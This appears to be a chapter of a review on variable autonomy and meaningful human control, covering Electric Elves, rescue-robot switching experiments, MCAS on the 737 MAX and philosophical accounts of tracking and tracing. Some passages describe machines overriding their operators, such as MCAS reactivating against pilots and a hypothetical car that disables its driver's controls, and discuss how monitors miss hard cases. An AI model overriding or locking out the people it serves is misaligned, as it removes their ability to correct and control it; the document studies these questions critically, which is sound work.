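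No strategy is best in every situation. Extra time helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate, because a person who is very likely to reply will do so without it and one who is very unlikely to reply won't use it. Scerri and colleagues calculated the best strategy for each of several randomly generated groups of 3 to 25 possible decision makers. In 70% of cases, that strategy included more than one transfer of control.

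### Planning with a Markov decision process

In practice, a user's chance of replying changes when they leave their desk. The researchers therefore modelled the problem as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of what happens next. For a meeting, the state includes who controls the decision, whether the user has replied, how long remains before the meeting, and where the user is. At each step Friday can ask the user, wait, postpone or cancel the meeting, or announce that the user will or won't attend.

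Each outcome has a reward or a penalty. Friday receives a reward if the meeting takes place, and a larger one if its user is there. It receives a penalty if colleagues have to wait or if it moves the meeting, and the penalty for contacting the user is larger for a phone message than for a box on their screen. A fourth postponement has an infinite penalty, which rules it out. A standard algorithm called value iteration then finds the best action in each state by repeatedly updating the state's value from the values of the states that could follow it. Each meeting had 2,800 states. In one resulting plan, Friday asks the user, waits if there is no answer, and later postpones the meeting by 15 minutes on its own authority.

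Once the system was in use, some people wanted more control over when Friday would consult them, so Scerri and colleagues added constraints that let users forbid or require particular actions. Some users forbade Friday to move meetings to lunchtime. Users who always answered in their office could require Friday to ask them there. Friday satisfied the prohibitions first and then the requirements, and chose the plan with the highest expected utility from those that remained. Together, the users' ten constraints removed 1,180 of 2,760 states from consideration.

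Ten people used Electric Elves heavily between June and December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings were postponed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes without the user. The system automatically chose the presenters for five of seven research meetings, and a human chose the other two in unusual circumstances, such as a first-time visitor. The agents never repeated the serious mistakes of the earlier version, and their remaining errors were mostly minor, such as consulting the user a few minutes too soon.

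This is good evidence that the planned strategies were better than the fixed time limit, at least for this group. It is weaker evidence that they were the best available, because the researchers had no objective measure of the right decision and were among the users. The users also adapted to the agents, and some began arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and moved the meeting.

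The model's scores also call for some caution. For a small meeting with the user in their office, an immediate decision by Friday scored 14.8, asking and then deciding scored 41.9, and waiting indefinitely scored −277. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, waiting indefinitely scored about −2 × 10¹⁷. That score is far out of proportion to the time any meeting could waste, because the model makes the penalty for waiting grow exponentially, a form that Scerri and colleagues chose partly because it made the mathematics cleaner. The ranking is believable, but the size of the gap mostly reflects the exponential form.

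### Estimating whether the human will step in

Scerri and colleagues estimated in advance how quickly people would reply. Flip-Team, a newer method from *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026), estimates during operation how likely the human is to intervene. The human supervises a machine and can override it, and only one of them has control at a time. The human and the machine both aim to minimise the same total penalty, which includes poor performance and the effort of switching.

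The central rule is fairly simple. Let s be the future cost that human control would save, and h the cost to the human of switching their attention to the task. If the machine hasn't asked for help, the override happens only with probability p, but the model charges h either way. Trying to override is therefore better than leaving the machine alone when ps is greater than h, or when

s > h / p

If h is 2, an attentive supervisor with a p of 0.8 should step in once the saving exceeds 2.5. For a supervisor with a p of 0.25, the saving has to exceed 8. Banik and Hovakimyan propose updating p from the interventions the system observes.

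They tested the switching rule on holding a quadrotor drone at the right altitude, where it had a lower cost than leaving either the human or the machine in control throughout. They left matching p to real operators for future work, so the method's value with real people is still unknown. One difficulty is that p combines trust, workload and the importance of the task in one number. A supervisor who rarely intervenes because the machine is doing well could have the same p as one who is too tired to notice that it is doing badly. The rule would leave the machine in control for longer in both cases.

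### What the numbers leave out

Somebody has to choose the utilities. In LookOut, the user could choose them, and was also the person the program might annoy. In Electric Elves, much of the burden of waiting fell on the user's colleagues, and the designers decided how much weight to give their time. When the researchers raised that weight in an experiment, Friday at first consulted its user more often, then less often as the risk of a slow reply became too great. Choosing a weight can therefore move decisions from a person to a machine without anyone discussing who should make them. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, warn that combining several people's positions into one recommendation can hide whose priorities prevailed. A single utility for a whole team can hide this too.

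Reasonable people disagree about how to weigh some harms, and the formula provides no way to settle the disagreement. Suppose the rescue robot's operator stops to look at what may be a hand under a slab while other people may be trapped further in. To calculate how long the robot should wait before moving on, someone would have to decide how many minutes of delay to the others are worth a given chance of finding this person. In the worked example, a designer who thought the agent's mistakes were more serious might rate its decisions at 4 instead of 6, which would raise the best waiting time from 8 minutes to 12.

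An alternative is to set rules that utility cannot outweigh, as Friday's users did with their constraints. Bakirtzis, Chiou and Theodorou (2024), in *Negotiating Control*, suggest a more elaborate version. One part of their system learns from rewards, which it adjusts using records of what people did when they had control. Another part uses logic to check the system's behaviour against social and ethical norms, and a third settles the autonomy level when the first two conflict. The paper reports no experiments. Its approach could prevent a machine from trading away something that should never be traded, but someone would still have to write the norms and decide which allow exceptions.

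The calculation also depends on how good the human's decision would be. Friday treated any answer from its user as correct. If the human's decision in the worked example has a quality of 7 instead of 10, asking and waiting eight minutes is worth only about 5.6, less than if the agent had decided at once. Mirsky and colleagues similarly argue that when today's AI agents refer a decision to a person, it doesn't help if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. They think transfer-of-control strategies could govern when such agents act, ask or return control, but the models would need to include whether an action is reversible, what the agent has permission to do, and whether a human is available.

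The human's availability depends partly on how often the agents ask. Scerri and colleagues treated each decision in isolation, although they recognised that people answer each question more slowly when they have many decisions to make. If extra questions halved the reply rate in the worked example to 0.05 a minute, the best waiting time would fall to four minutes. The human would then make about 18% of the decisions instead of 55%, and this would be optimal according to the calculation.

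## Who may change the level of autonomy

Calculating when to transfer control is useful only if a person or machine has the authority to act on the result. In Electric Elves, Friday could take a decision back from its user only because its designers had allowed it to. Designers can choose human-initiative control, mixed-initiative control, or an arrangement in which only the machine may change the level, which *A Mini-Review on Mobile Manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (2024) calls AI-initiative. That review restricts "adjustable autonomy" to human-initiative systems, although other authors use the phrase for all three arrangements.

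### The case for each arrangement

Human-initiative control relies on things the operator knows but sensors don't measure, such as why they have stopped and what they mean to do next. Nobody loses control unexpectedly, and if the level changed, an investigator knows who changed it. This approach typically fails when the level needs changing and nobody changes it. The operator may be busy, unconscious or out of radio contact, and the robot stays where it is.

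If only the machine can change the level, the operator doesn't have to think about when to switch. *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle* describes a simulated car that adjusted its steering response according to its location on the road. The researchers expected this to take less effort than pressing a button, because the driver could concentrate on driving. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* lists possible triggers other than location: critical events, the operator's performance, their physiology, a model of their thinking, or a combination of these.

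When a machine initiates the change, the typical failure is that it transfers control at the wrong moment to someone who can't refuse it. Triggers based on the operator's state are especially hard to interpret. *Adaptive automation* describes systems that would reduce automation to re-engage an inattentive person and increase it to help an overloaded one. A driver who looks away from the road could be either inattentive or overloaded, and the two conditions call for opposite changes. *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* argues more generally that a credible measurement doesn't necessarily identify a psychological state, predict harm or justify intervening.

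Mixed-initiative control lets the machine act if the operator is incapacitated, and lets the operator act if the machine misjudges the situation. But each can also undo what the other has just done.

### The rescue-robot experiments

Chiou and colleagues tested all three arrangements on the rescue robot. Their switcher keeps a running value of the robot's shortfall in speed, using the formula

E_t = 0.06 e_t + 0.94 E_{t−1}

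where e_t is the latest shortfall and E_{t−1} is the previous running value. The largest shortfall the software recognises is 0.1 metres per second, so if a robot that was on schedule stops dead, the running value takes about 20 updates to pass 0.07. In a pilot test, a version that switched whenever the value passed this threshold did so far too often. The final version grades the shortfall as small, medium or large, with overlapping boundaries, and changes the level only if the shortfall counts as large. It then waits a couple of seconds before it can make another change.

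In the first experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot through an arena and back. In one area, artificial noise disrupted the laser scanner and made autonomous navigation worse. In another, the operator had to judge whether pairs of drawings showed the same three-dimensional object, which left less attention for driving.

The second experiment used a real robot in a university building, with 12 people. They visited three places in turn, looking in each for a hazard sign and a "victim", represented by a toy meerkat if alive or a teddy bear if dead. They also had to sketch what they found on a floor plan. A box that wasn't on the robot's map narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces confused the laser, and the wireless signal was weak in one office.

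*Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (Chiou, Talha and Stolkin, 2023) reports a third experiment, again in simulation. Ten people used human-initiative control and ten used mixed-initiative control, and each person repeated the same task five times.

| Experiment and measure | Human-initiative | Mixed-initiative | Robot-initiative | Joypad only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 16 people: time (seconds) | 418.5 | 374.2 | 392.3 | – |
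| Workload score | 43.6 | 33.2 | 28.9 | – |
| Changes of level | 10.4 | 13.6 | 3.1 | – |
| Real robot, 12 people: time (seconds) | 327.9 | 349.5 | – | 366.3 |
| Workload score | 25.9 | 29.9 | – | 38.9 |
| Changes of level | 9.1 | 15.1 | – | – |
| Simulation, 20 people, fifth trial: time (seconds) | 280.1 | 281.6 | – | – |
| Workload score (after all five trials) | 31.0 | 37.5 | – | – |
| Changes of level | 3.0 | 3.7 | – | – |

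The first experiment seems to favour letting the machine change the level, but the same 16 people had produced its human-initiative figures seven months earlier, so they had already practised by the time they tried the other two arrangements. The software also made only 1.3 of the 13.6 changes in the mixed-initiative trials, and none for four participants. Knowing that it would step in may still have helped. One participant said that "even if I completely neglect the robot, at least it will do something meaningful".

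With the real robot, human-initiative control was significantly faster than the joypad alone. Mixed-initiative control did not differ significantly in speed from either. The third experiment found no significant difference between human-initiative and mixed-initiative control in driving time, collisions or workload, and Chiou and colleagues concluded that learning partly explained the earlier advantage. People were still improving after about 75 minutes, and an experienced operator took 272 to 273 seconds, less than any group's average. Comparisons made after brief training can therefore be misleading.

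The switcher also changed the level of autonomy less often as operators gained practice, from an average of 1.3 times in the first trial to 0.6 in the fifth, although the fall wasn't statistically significant. It made no changes when the experienced operator drove. On an ordinary navigation task, a mixed-initiative system used by a skilled person may behave almost like a human-initiative one. It would help mainly when the operator is overwhelmed or cut off, which these experiments hardly tested.

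In the first experiment, people reported the lowest workload when they had no say over the level of autonomy. A low workload score may mean that a system is comfortable to use, but it is poor evidence that the person is in control.

### Conflicts over control

Operators of the real robot sometimes left the expected route, for instance to read a hazard sign more closely. The switching software detected a loss of progress and switched to autonomous driving, and the operators switched back. Chiou and colleagues called this "conflict for control". In the mixed-initiative trials, the software made an average of 3.4 changes per trial and the operators made about 11.7, compared with 9.1 when only the operators could change the level, which is consistent with such conflicts. Trials with more changes by the software took longer, possibly because the conflicts slowed people down or because the software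 stepped in more often for people who were already slow.

Another problem arises when the switcher gives control to someone who can't use it, since its design relies on whoever takes over being able to correct the shortfall. In *Human operator cognitive availability aware Mixed-Initiative control*, Petousakis, Chiou and colleagues (2021) made the sensor noise overlap with the object-matching task. The original switcher then handed the driving to operators who were busy with the drawings, and some of them were frustrated. A new version used a webcam to estimate which way the operator's head was turned, and kept the robot driving itself when they weren't facing the screen. Performance and workload didn't differ significantly between the two versions, but with only eight participants the experiment could have missed a real effect.

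*A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues, 2022) added an estimate of the operator's intended destination, based on the robot's distance from each possible goal and the direction it was facing. If the operator seemed to be exploring one of these places, the software left them in control even if progress was slow. Thirteen people tried the old and new versions in simulation. Conflicts noted by the experimenters fell from an average of 9.9 to 4.8 per trial, and collisions from 1.2 to 0.2. (The paper gives the p-value for collisions as 0.23, probably a misprint, since the test statistic implies 0.023.) The time taken was about the same.

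That is the best evidence that a mixed-initiative system can respond better to an operator's reasons. The response depended on prior knowledge of the area and its points of interest, which allowed the software to recognise exploration. But if an operator stops beside an unmapped slab because they have seen what may be a hand, the software may have no matching goal to infer.

Another approach changes how the human and the machine settle a disagreement. Panagopoulos and colleagues cite a manufacturing system in which a transfer requires the consent of the side that didn't propose it. They also cite a scheme in which human and machine negotiate and make concessions over time. Bakirtzis and colleagues propose an interface for negotiating the level of autonomy. Negotiation could protect an operator in the middle of a manoeuvre, but it takes time and requires the human to be able to answer.

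### Trust and locus of control

In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021) questioned the 20 people in the training experiment after each trial. In the mixed-initiative group, average trust in the robot rose from 4.6 to 4.9 out of 5 between the first and last trials, and operators' confidence in their own performance rose from 3.75 to 4.5. The human-initiative group showed no significant change, but the two groups' overall averages didn't differ significantly. Mixed-initiative operators who reported a better shared understanding with the robot changed the level of autonomy less often and finished sooner.

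The researchers also measured locus of control, which is how strongly people believe that events in their lives depend on their own actions. In the human-initiative group, people who believed this more strongly (those with a more internal locus) trusted the robot less. The mixed-initiative group showed no such relationship. One possible explanation is that people who feel solely responsible for the result are reluctant to rely on a machine that never takes the initiative.

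These correlations come from groups of ten, and nobody in the sample had a strongly external locus of control. The questions also didn't separate trust in the robot's driving from trust in its decisions about who should drive. A person might reasonably trust a robot to follow a corridor but not to decide when to take control from them.

### Comparisons outside the rescue robot

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, usually call automation "adaptable" if the user changes its level and "adaptive" if the machine does. In one experiment, 36 people spent three hours learning to run a simulated, highly automated process plant, then ran it for four hours in noise and in quiet. One group set the level of automation themselves. For the others, it changed in response to particular events or to their performance. No arrangement clearly produced the best results, but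 people who set the level themselves managed the plant more actively. In this line of research, people who set the level also reported more self-confidence under stress, while changes triggered by performance sometimes increased workload, fatigue and anxiety.

In a related experiment with 60 people, operators always chose the level of automation themselves, but they did so freely, after a prompt, or because the system required a choice. All three methods reduced the harmful effects of noise, partly because people chose high levels of automation. People under stress can apparently delegate sensibly when allowed to, at least after four hours of training.

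*Sharing but Not Caring* (Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues, 2025) compared a telepresence robot whose user switched between direct and automatic driving with one that drove itself while the user influenced its path. In two studies of 20 people each, sharing control didn't make navigation less efficient, but it didn't significantly reduce the load on the user either. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) tested people operating two robot arms. In the first task, those without assistance rated their mental workload 4.3 on average, compared with 5.9 and 6.2 in two groups with assistance. By the second task, the averages were closer, at 7.4, 7.9 and 8.0. The paper attributes the early gap to the effort of adapting to the machine's interventions, which can cause friction when operators aren't aware that authority has shifted.

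There is little evidence that people do better on routine tasks when the machine can change the level of autonomy. The stronger argument for giving it that authority is that the human can't always act in time in an emergency.

### Overriding a human when there is no time to ask

Toshiyuki Inagaki, a Japanese researcher on human–machine systems, challenged the principle that a human must always have the final authority. One of his examples is an engine failure during take-off. Up to a certain speed, the aircraft can still stop on the runway. Above it, the crew should normally continue the take-off. If an engine fails just below that speed, a pilot who takes two seconds to recognise the failure and react may brake too late, because an aircraft moving at 70 metres per second covers 140 metres of runway in that time. A machine could brake almost at once. If the warning comes earlier, the pilot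 has time to consider whether it is genuine and may judge better than the machine. Inagaki therefore concluded that authority should depend on the situation, and that the machine should sometimes be able to act without permission.

Fighter aircraft provide the best practical support for his argument. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force introduced on F-16s in 2014, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. In 2016 a student pilot in Arizona blacked out during a hard turn, and his aircraft dived towards the ground. The system recovered the aircraft while his instructor was calling him on the radio. The US Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

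The system's designers ranked avoiding harm and not interfering with the pilot above preventing every collision. It therefore acts as late as it can, and the pilot can override it. It also assumes that the pilot doesn't want to hit the ground, which is almost always true. The rescue robot's switcher has to infer the operator's purpose from much weaker evidence, usually when there would be time to ask. *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* describes a more speculative possibility, in which automation detects a person's intended movement from their brain activity and carries it out sooner than they could.

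### The Boeing 737 MAX

The same kind of authority went wrong on the Boeing 737 MAX. Its flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a large adjustable surface on the tail. It was meant to act when the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, but it took that angle from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor's readings were wrong. The captain countered the software more than 20 times, but it kept reactivating, and the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people.

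The pilots could in principle overrule MCAS. A switch on the control wheel moved the stabiliser back, and two other switches cut the power to its motor. A crew flying the same aircraft the day before had met the same fault, cut the power and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Pulling back on the control column also didn't stop MCAS, although it stopped other automatic movements of the stabiliser on the 737.

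After the first crash, Boeing reminded crews of the procedure for cutting power to the motor. The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 cut the power in March 2019, but at high speed they couldn't turn the manual wheel against the force of the air on the tail. They had a formal right to take control but no practical way to exercise it. Power to the motor was later restored, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

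Inagaki's argument still holds after these crashes, but they show how much it depends on the machine having accurate information. MCAS acted repeatedly on an unreliable reading from one sensor, and there was no emergency until it did. Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and does not activate MCAS if they disagree. MCAS now acts only once for each high reading, and the pilots can always counter it with the control column.

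### Recognising the hard cases

If a machine decides when to involve a human, its errors can keep the human from seeing decisions that need human judgment. This is the recognition problem. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes that a robot faced with a moral dilemma, such as whether to continue watching a building or help to evacuate a civilian, should refer it to a human teammate. But a robot that mistakes the civilian for part of the background won't detect the dilemma, so it will continue its task and the human will have no reason to think that anything is wrong. An AI agent that decides when to ask its user has the same problem.

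One reply is to set a conservative threshold, so that the machine refers a case to a human even when its estimated uncertainty is low. To see the drawback, suppose that 100 of 1,000 decisions are hard enough to need a human.

| Threshold | Hard cases referred | Easy cases referred | Total the human sees | Hard cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80 | 90 | 170 | 20 |
| Conservative | 95 | 360 | 455 | 5 |

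The conservative threshold misses far fewer hard cases, but nearly four-fifths of the cases the human sees are now easy. The human has less time for each decision and more reason to approve without looking closely. A lower threshold also doesn't help when the machine registers no uncertainty at all, as with MCAS and its faulty sensor.

Independent monitors deal with that weakness better. If a second monitor also misses one hard case in five, but its errors are unrelated to the first monitor's, together they miss about 4 hard cases in 100 instead of 20. If both monitors use the same broken sensor, however, the second may add almost nothing. Comparing two sensors also doesn't show which one is right when they disagree, so the revised MCAS deactivates instead of relying on either one.

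A third reply is to let the human take control at any time, even without a request from the machine. This is the only one of these safeguards that doesn't rely on a machine to detect a problem. The human still has to notice the problem, though, and may never do so if they see only the cases the machine refers. They could also check a random sample of the decisions it kept. With the ordinary threshold in the example, the machine keeps 830 decisions, 20 of them hard, so a sample of 100 would contain two or three hard ones on average. Checking the sample would give the supervisor some idea of what the machine was missing, but usually too late to change those decisions.

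## The argument that variable autonomy secures meaningful human control

The option of taking control doesn't by itself give a supervisor meaningful human control. Methnani and colleagues argue that variable autonomy secures it in another way, through the decisions designers must make before any transfer can work. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Meaningful human control requires accountability, responsibility and transparency.
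2. A variable-autonomy system works only if its designers have defined who does what, what triggers a transfer of control, and what information the person taking over will get.
3. Those roles, triggers and information supply accountability, responsibility and transparency.
4. Variable autonomy therefore ensures meaningful human control.

Accountability, in their usage, means that someone must answer for an event afterwards, whether to a court, a professional body, elected politicians, auditors or the public. Responsibility concerns the future, and includes making a system robust and giving it ways to respond to people's moral reasons. Transparency includes telling users enough to know when to trust the machine, and keeping records that show an investigator who decided what.

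The second premise starts from the fact that running software can't transfer a task to someone unless its designers have already decided which tasks it can transfer, who can take them and what should trigger the transfer. Methnani and colleagues want designers to define roles for everyone involved, including developers, bystanders and policymakers, and they call variable autonomy an instance of "accountability by design".

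### Three values and two conditions

Methnani and colleagues sometimes say that the three values are necessary for meaningful control and sometimes that they constitute it. The conclusion follows only if they constitute it. If they are merely necessary, a system could have all three and still lack something else that control requires.

They also accept that meaningful control requires tracking and tracing, so the three values would have to cover both conditions. Accountability and transparency come close to covering tracing, since both help an investigator find the person behind a decision, but tracing also requires that person to understand the system. A company can keep perfect records and name an employee to answer for a system that the employee has never understood.

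Tracking fits the argument less well. The argument treats it as part of responsibility, but defining roles, triggers and information doesn't produce it. The rescue robot's designers defined all three, yet the robot will still drive away from what may be a hand under a slab. The designers could explain exactly why, which would help an inquiry but wouldn't make the robot respond to the operator's reason for stopping.

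### Good design and variable autonomy

Methnani and colleagues say that variable autonomy needs explicit roles to be effective, but a system can change its level of autonomy without them. MCAS, for example, took over the stabiliser in flight although Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. Reinmund and colleagues describe switching software that uses a learning algorithm to predict whether the human or the robot would do a task more efficiently. Such a system may have no written trigger for switching control.

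Their review also suggests that designers seldom hold the wide discussion the argument assumes. In the papers they examined, researchers mostly wanted to improve performance, and they considered the operator but not passengers or bystanders. Students or members of the research team often played the operator. Explicit roles also aren't unique to variable autonomy. A bank can precisely define the role of an employee who approves every loan, even if that arrangement never changes during operation.

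The second premise is strongest when designers fix the changes in autonomy in advance. Reinmund and colleagues describe a system called Assigned Responsibility, in which designers give each segment of a task an autonomy level before work starts, and the robot changes level as it moves between segments. The designers can then state exactly when the machine will be in charge and check this against legal and ethical requirements. But such a system copes less well with surprises, and coping with changing conditions was the main reason to prefer variable autonomy to a fixed arrangement.

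Methnani and colleagues add several caveats. Someone or something must first identify the decisions that need human input. Whoever receives such a decision must be able, available and authorised to make it, and the transfer must not cause harmful delay or confusion. A design that relies on a human taking over at once may fail badly in a high-risk situation. Too much information can overload people and reduce their situation awareness, while people who know too little about a machine may trust it too much or too little. The paper left quantitative analysis for later work. These conditions make the claim much more plausible but also weaker, because variable autonomy then supports meaningful human control only when decisions are transferred to people who can make them.

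Reinmund and colleagues ask instead how designers can make variable autonomy itself responsible. One of their examples is a care robot that helps older people with their medication. Some people may need only a spoken reminder, while someone with dementia may need a robot that moves around the house and does more for them. Varying the robot's autonomy brings its own risks, because too much or too little could lead to missed medication or make a person lose their sense of independence.

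Seven of their 11 guidelines concern the design process, including assessing ethical risks and consulting people, such as relatives and care workers, who are affected by the robot but don't operate it. The other four concern the product: who may change the level of autonomy, how finely control can be divided, how far to fix changes in advance, and what should trigger them. A trigger that relies on cameras or microphones in someone's home may record private information. Designers need most of this advice because variable autonomy doesn't make a design responsible by itself.

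### The Apple Card

Methnani and colleagues work through the example of the Apple Card in detail. In November 2019 New York's financial regulator began to investigate the card, for which Goldman Sachs supplied the lending system. Some men had received much higher credit limits than their wives, sometimes even though the wife had a better credit score. Customers who complained were told that an algorithm had made the decision, and Apple's representatives couldn't say more because they couldn't see how Goldman's system worked. Customers also had to wait six months to appeal.

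The New York State Department of Financial Services published its findings in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). Crowdfund Insider reported that the department had analysed data on about 400,000 New York applicants and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. According to Banking Dive, it did find that poor customer service and a perceived lack of transparency had undermined trust in the decisions.

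Methnani and colleagues argue that variable autonomy could have avoided the investigation. Everyone in the chain would have had a defined role and the information needed to perform it, and a customer could have reached someone able to explain or correct the decision. They consider it infeasible for a person to watch every decision. Audits and better training data might help with bias, but they would not have given customers an answer.

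Whether this is variable autonomy depends on what the person at the other end can do. If a clerk can only explain a credit limit, the system is more transparent, but the software still makes every decision. A clerk who can also set a new limit takes over that decision, though only after the software's version has taken effect, and the software still sets everyone else's limit. This is an ordinary appeals procedure, and counting it as variable autonomy would mean counting almost any automated service with a complaints department. A clearer case would be a rule that sent some applications to a human before the decision, for instance when two spouses with shared finances were about to get very different limits.

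According to Banking Dive, the companies responded by changing the six-month rule, trying to improve transparency and helping rejected applicants improve their credit. These measures address the regulator's criticisms but do not change who sets the limit.

The case also shows how a system could have the three values without tracking. Methnani and colleagues cite the regulator's observation that credit scores can perpetuate inequality even when lenders calculate them lawfully. A well-informed clerk could explain such a score truthfully and answer for it, even if the customer's complaint that it was unfair had no effect.

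### Whose reasons a car follows

A transfer of control can change whose reasons a system tracks. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, examine this in dual-mode cars, which can drive themselves or let the driver drive. They treat tracking and tracing as matters of degree, so a transfer can make control more or less meaningful without securing or destroying it.

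They arrange reasons by how closely each influences the car's behaviour. The most immediate, or proximal, reasons are intentions such as braking now. Next come plans for a manoeuvre, such as overtaking, and then plans for the journey, such as getting home safely. The most distant, or distal, reasons are laws, norms and society's values. One movement of the wheel can have several reasons, as when a driver steers right to leave the motorway, get home and be rested for work tomorrow.

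Switching a car between manual and automatic mode changes whose reasons it follows from moment to moment. The car follows the driver's immediate intentions in manual mode, while in automatic mode it follows the driver's choice of destination, but its designers and the traffic rules largely determine how it gets there.

In 2016 a Tesla in "Autopilot" mode failed to detect a lorry crossing its path, and the driver died. He was supposed to be ready to take over, and the car would have slowed if he had braked in time, so it was responsive to his immediate intentions. But he also wanted to arrive safely, and the car couldn't serve that aim by avoiding a lorry it hadn't detected. It also couldn't detect that he was unable to intervene, so it couldn't respond by coming to a gradual stop. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more human intervention doesn't always mean more meaningful control,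 and that better automation can sometimes increase that control.

They illustrate the point with an invented scene. Lucy is driving home by hand on a foggy winter night because she dislikes her car's autopilot. She can't see the wreck in her lane. Her car cuts the engine and steers gently round the wreck, and she pulls over to look.

Suppose instead that the autopilot is driving and has detected the wreck, but Lucy takes the wheel just before they reach it, and from then on the car responds only to her controls. She holds the wheel straight and hits the wreck. The handover brought control closer to Lucy but made tracking worse, because the autopilot would have served her plan to get home safely, whereas the car now follows an immediate intention that defeats the plan.

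A handover can also improve tracking. If a police officer were waving traffic onto the verge and the autopilot did not respond, it would be better for Lucy to take the wheel. The effect of a handover depends on whether the human or the system can detect and act on the reason that matters at that moment.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sketch a rule for Lucy's original car, under which it follows the driver's most immediate intention unless that conflicts with a more distant reason. The rule is more troubling in their companion scene, where John, who is using his autopilot, reaches the wreck and wants to drive past. He grabs the wheel and accelerates, but the car disables the controls, pulls over and tells him to get out and help, because it ranks the duty to rescue above his wish to get home. They offer the rule only as an example and accept that people can reasonably disagree about which reasons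 a car should put first.

Ranking reasons by distance also gives no clear answer when two distant reasons conflict, as when the law forbids a car to cross a solid line but concern for a cyclist's safety favours crossing it. In *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) interviewed experts on automated vehicles and found that the relevant reasons depend on context and often apply at the same time.

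### Which reasons count

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe reasons largely in terms of intentions and plans. Veluwenkamp (2022) objects that intentions and plans are the wrong things to track. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, usually a belief combined with a desire, whereas a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who takes an umbrella because they wrongly believe it will rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. He argues that the theories of responsibility behind meaningful human control depend on normative reasons. For example, a drug addict has strong motivating reasons to take the drug but lacks control because they can't act on the normative reasons to stop.

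On this view, the car shouldn't track Lucy's intention to drive straight on, because that intention rests on her false belief that the road is clear. The wreck is a reason to swerve, whatever she intends. This makes variable autonomy harder to defend, because a handover makes the machine respond to what a person intends. The handover improves tracking only if that person recognises the reasons that actually apply.

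Veluwenkamp's distinction seems right, but it is hard to build into a car. Someone has to decide which facts count as reasons and how the car should respond to them. In practice, a car designed to track normative reasons would follow its designers' beliefs about those reasons, and these beliefs could be mistaken too.

He also questions whether tracking can show who is responsible. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that identifying whose reasons a system follows helps to determine who controls it. That works if people have reasons of their own, such as a reason to visit someone because she is *their* mother. But according to some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, every moral reason applies to everyone. If preventing a crash is a reason for the driver, it is equally a reason for the designer and the regulator, so a car that responds to it isn't following one person's reasons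 rather than another's.

Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses to the problem. Supporters of the theory could deny that all moral reasons are shared, but they would have to reject some widely held moral views. They could have systems track people's actual motives, but the theory would then lose the support it draws from work on individual responsibility. He prefers the third option, which is to use tracking only to judge whether a system responds to the right reasons, and to use tracing alone to determine who is responsible.

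If he is right, a log of who had control at each moment isn't enough to determine who is responsible. An investigator also needs to know who understood the system and their own part in it. Suryana similarly reports from simulator experiments that data on driving behaviour can capture some aspects of tracking but can't establish tracing.

### Responsibility, authority and ability

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, propose four properties that engineers can design for. The one that bears most directly on transfers of control is a rule about the people involved, which they take from earlier work on human–machine systems:

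responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Nobody should be responsible for more than they have the authority to control, or have authority over more than they are able to control. Ability includes skill, information, tools and time. If a car alerts its driver to a danger at the last second, the driver has full authority over it but very little ability to use that authority. A manager may likewise have the final say over whom to hire but approve a software program's recommendations without assessing the candidates. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that this kind of final authority doesn't enable a person to act on their responsibility.

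A clerk handling Apple Card appeals could be in the same position. If the clerk had the power to change credit limits but couldn't see into Goldman's system and had only a few minutes for each complaint, their role would be explicit but they could do little with it.

Stating a role explicitly can even make the mismatch worse. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe how a carmaker that knows the limits of its system might shift responsibility to drivers through the terms and conditions. Those terms would state the driver's role clearly, but a driver who accepts them may badly overestimate the car or their own ability to take over in time.

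Variable autonomy makes the rule harder to satisfy because authority, ability and responsibility change at different speeds. Pressing a button can transfer authority at once. Ability returns more slowly because the person has to work out what is happening, and they may not recover skills lost through lack of practice in time. Responsibility may not change at all if a contract assigns it to the driver for the whole journey. Just after a handover, a person may therefore have full authority and responsibility but little ability.

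Designers could start the transfer earlier, or leave some authority with the machine until the person is ready. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues see promise in shared control, especially in complex situations that change quickly. Keeping the person involved throughout could help them stay able to act, though it would also make it harder to tell who did what.

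## Whether setting the autonomy level is itself meaningful control

A driver who has switched a car to automatic mode no longer decides when it brakes or changes lanes, and their main remaining power may be to switch it back. In many systems with variable autonomy, choosing the level is all the human does for long stretches, so it matters whether that choice can count as meaningful control over what the machine then does.

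### Why the setting might be enough

Whoever sets the autonomy level determines whether the machine can make decisions at all. If they can also revoke the setting at any time, the machine keeps making them only as long as they allow it.

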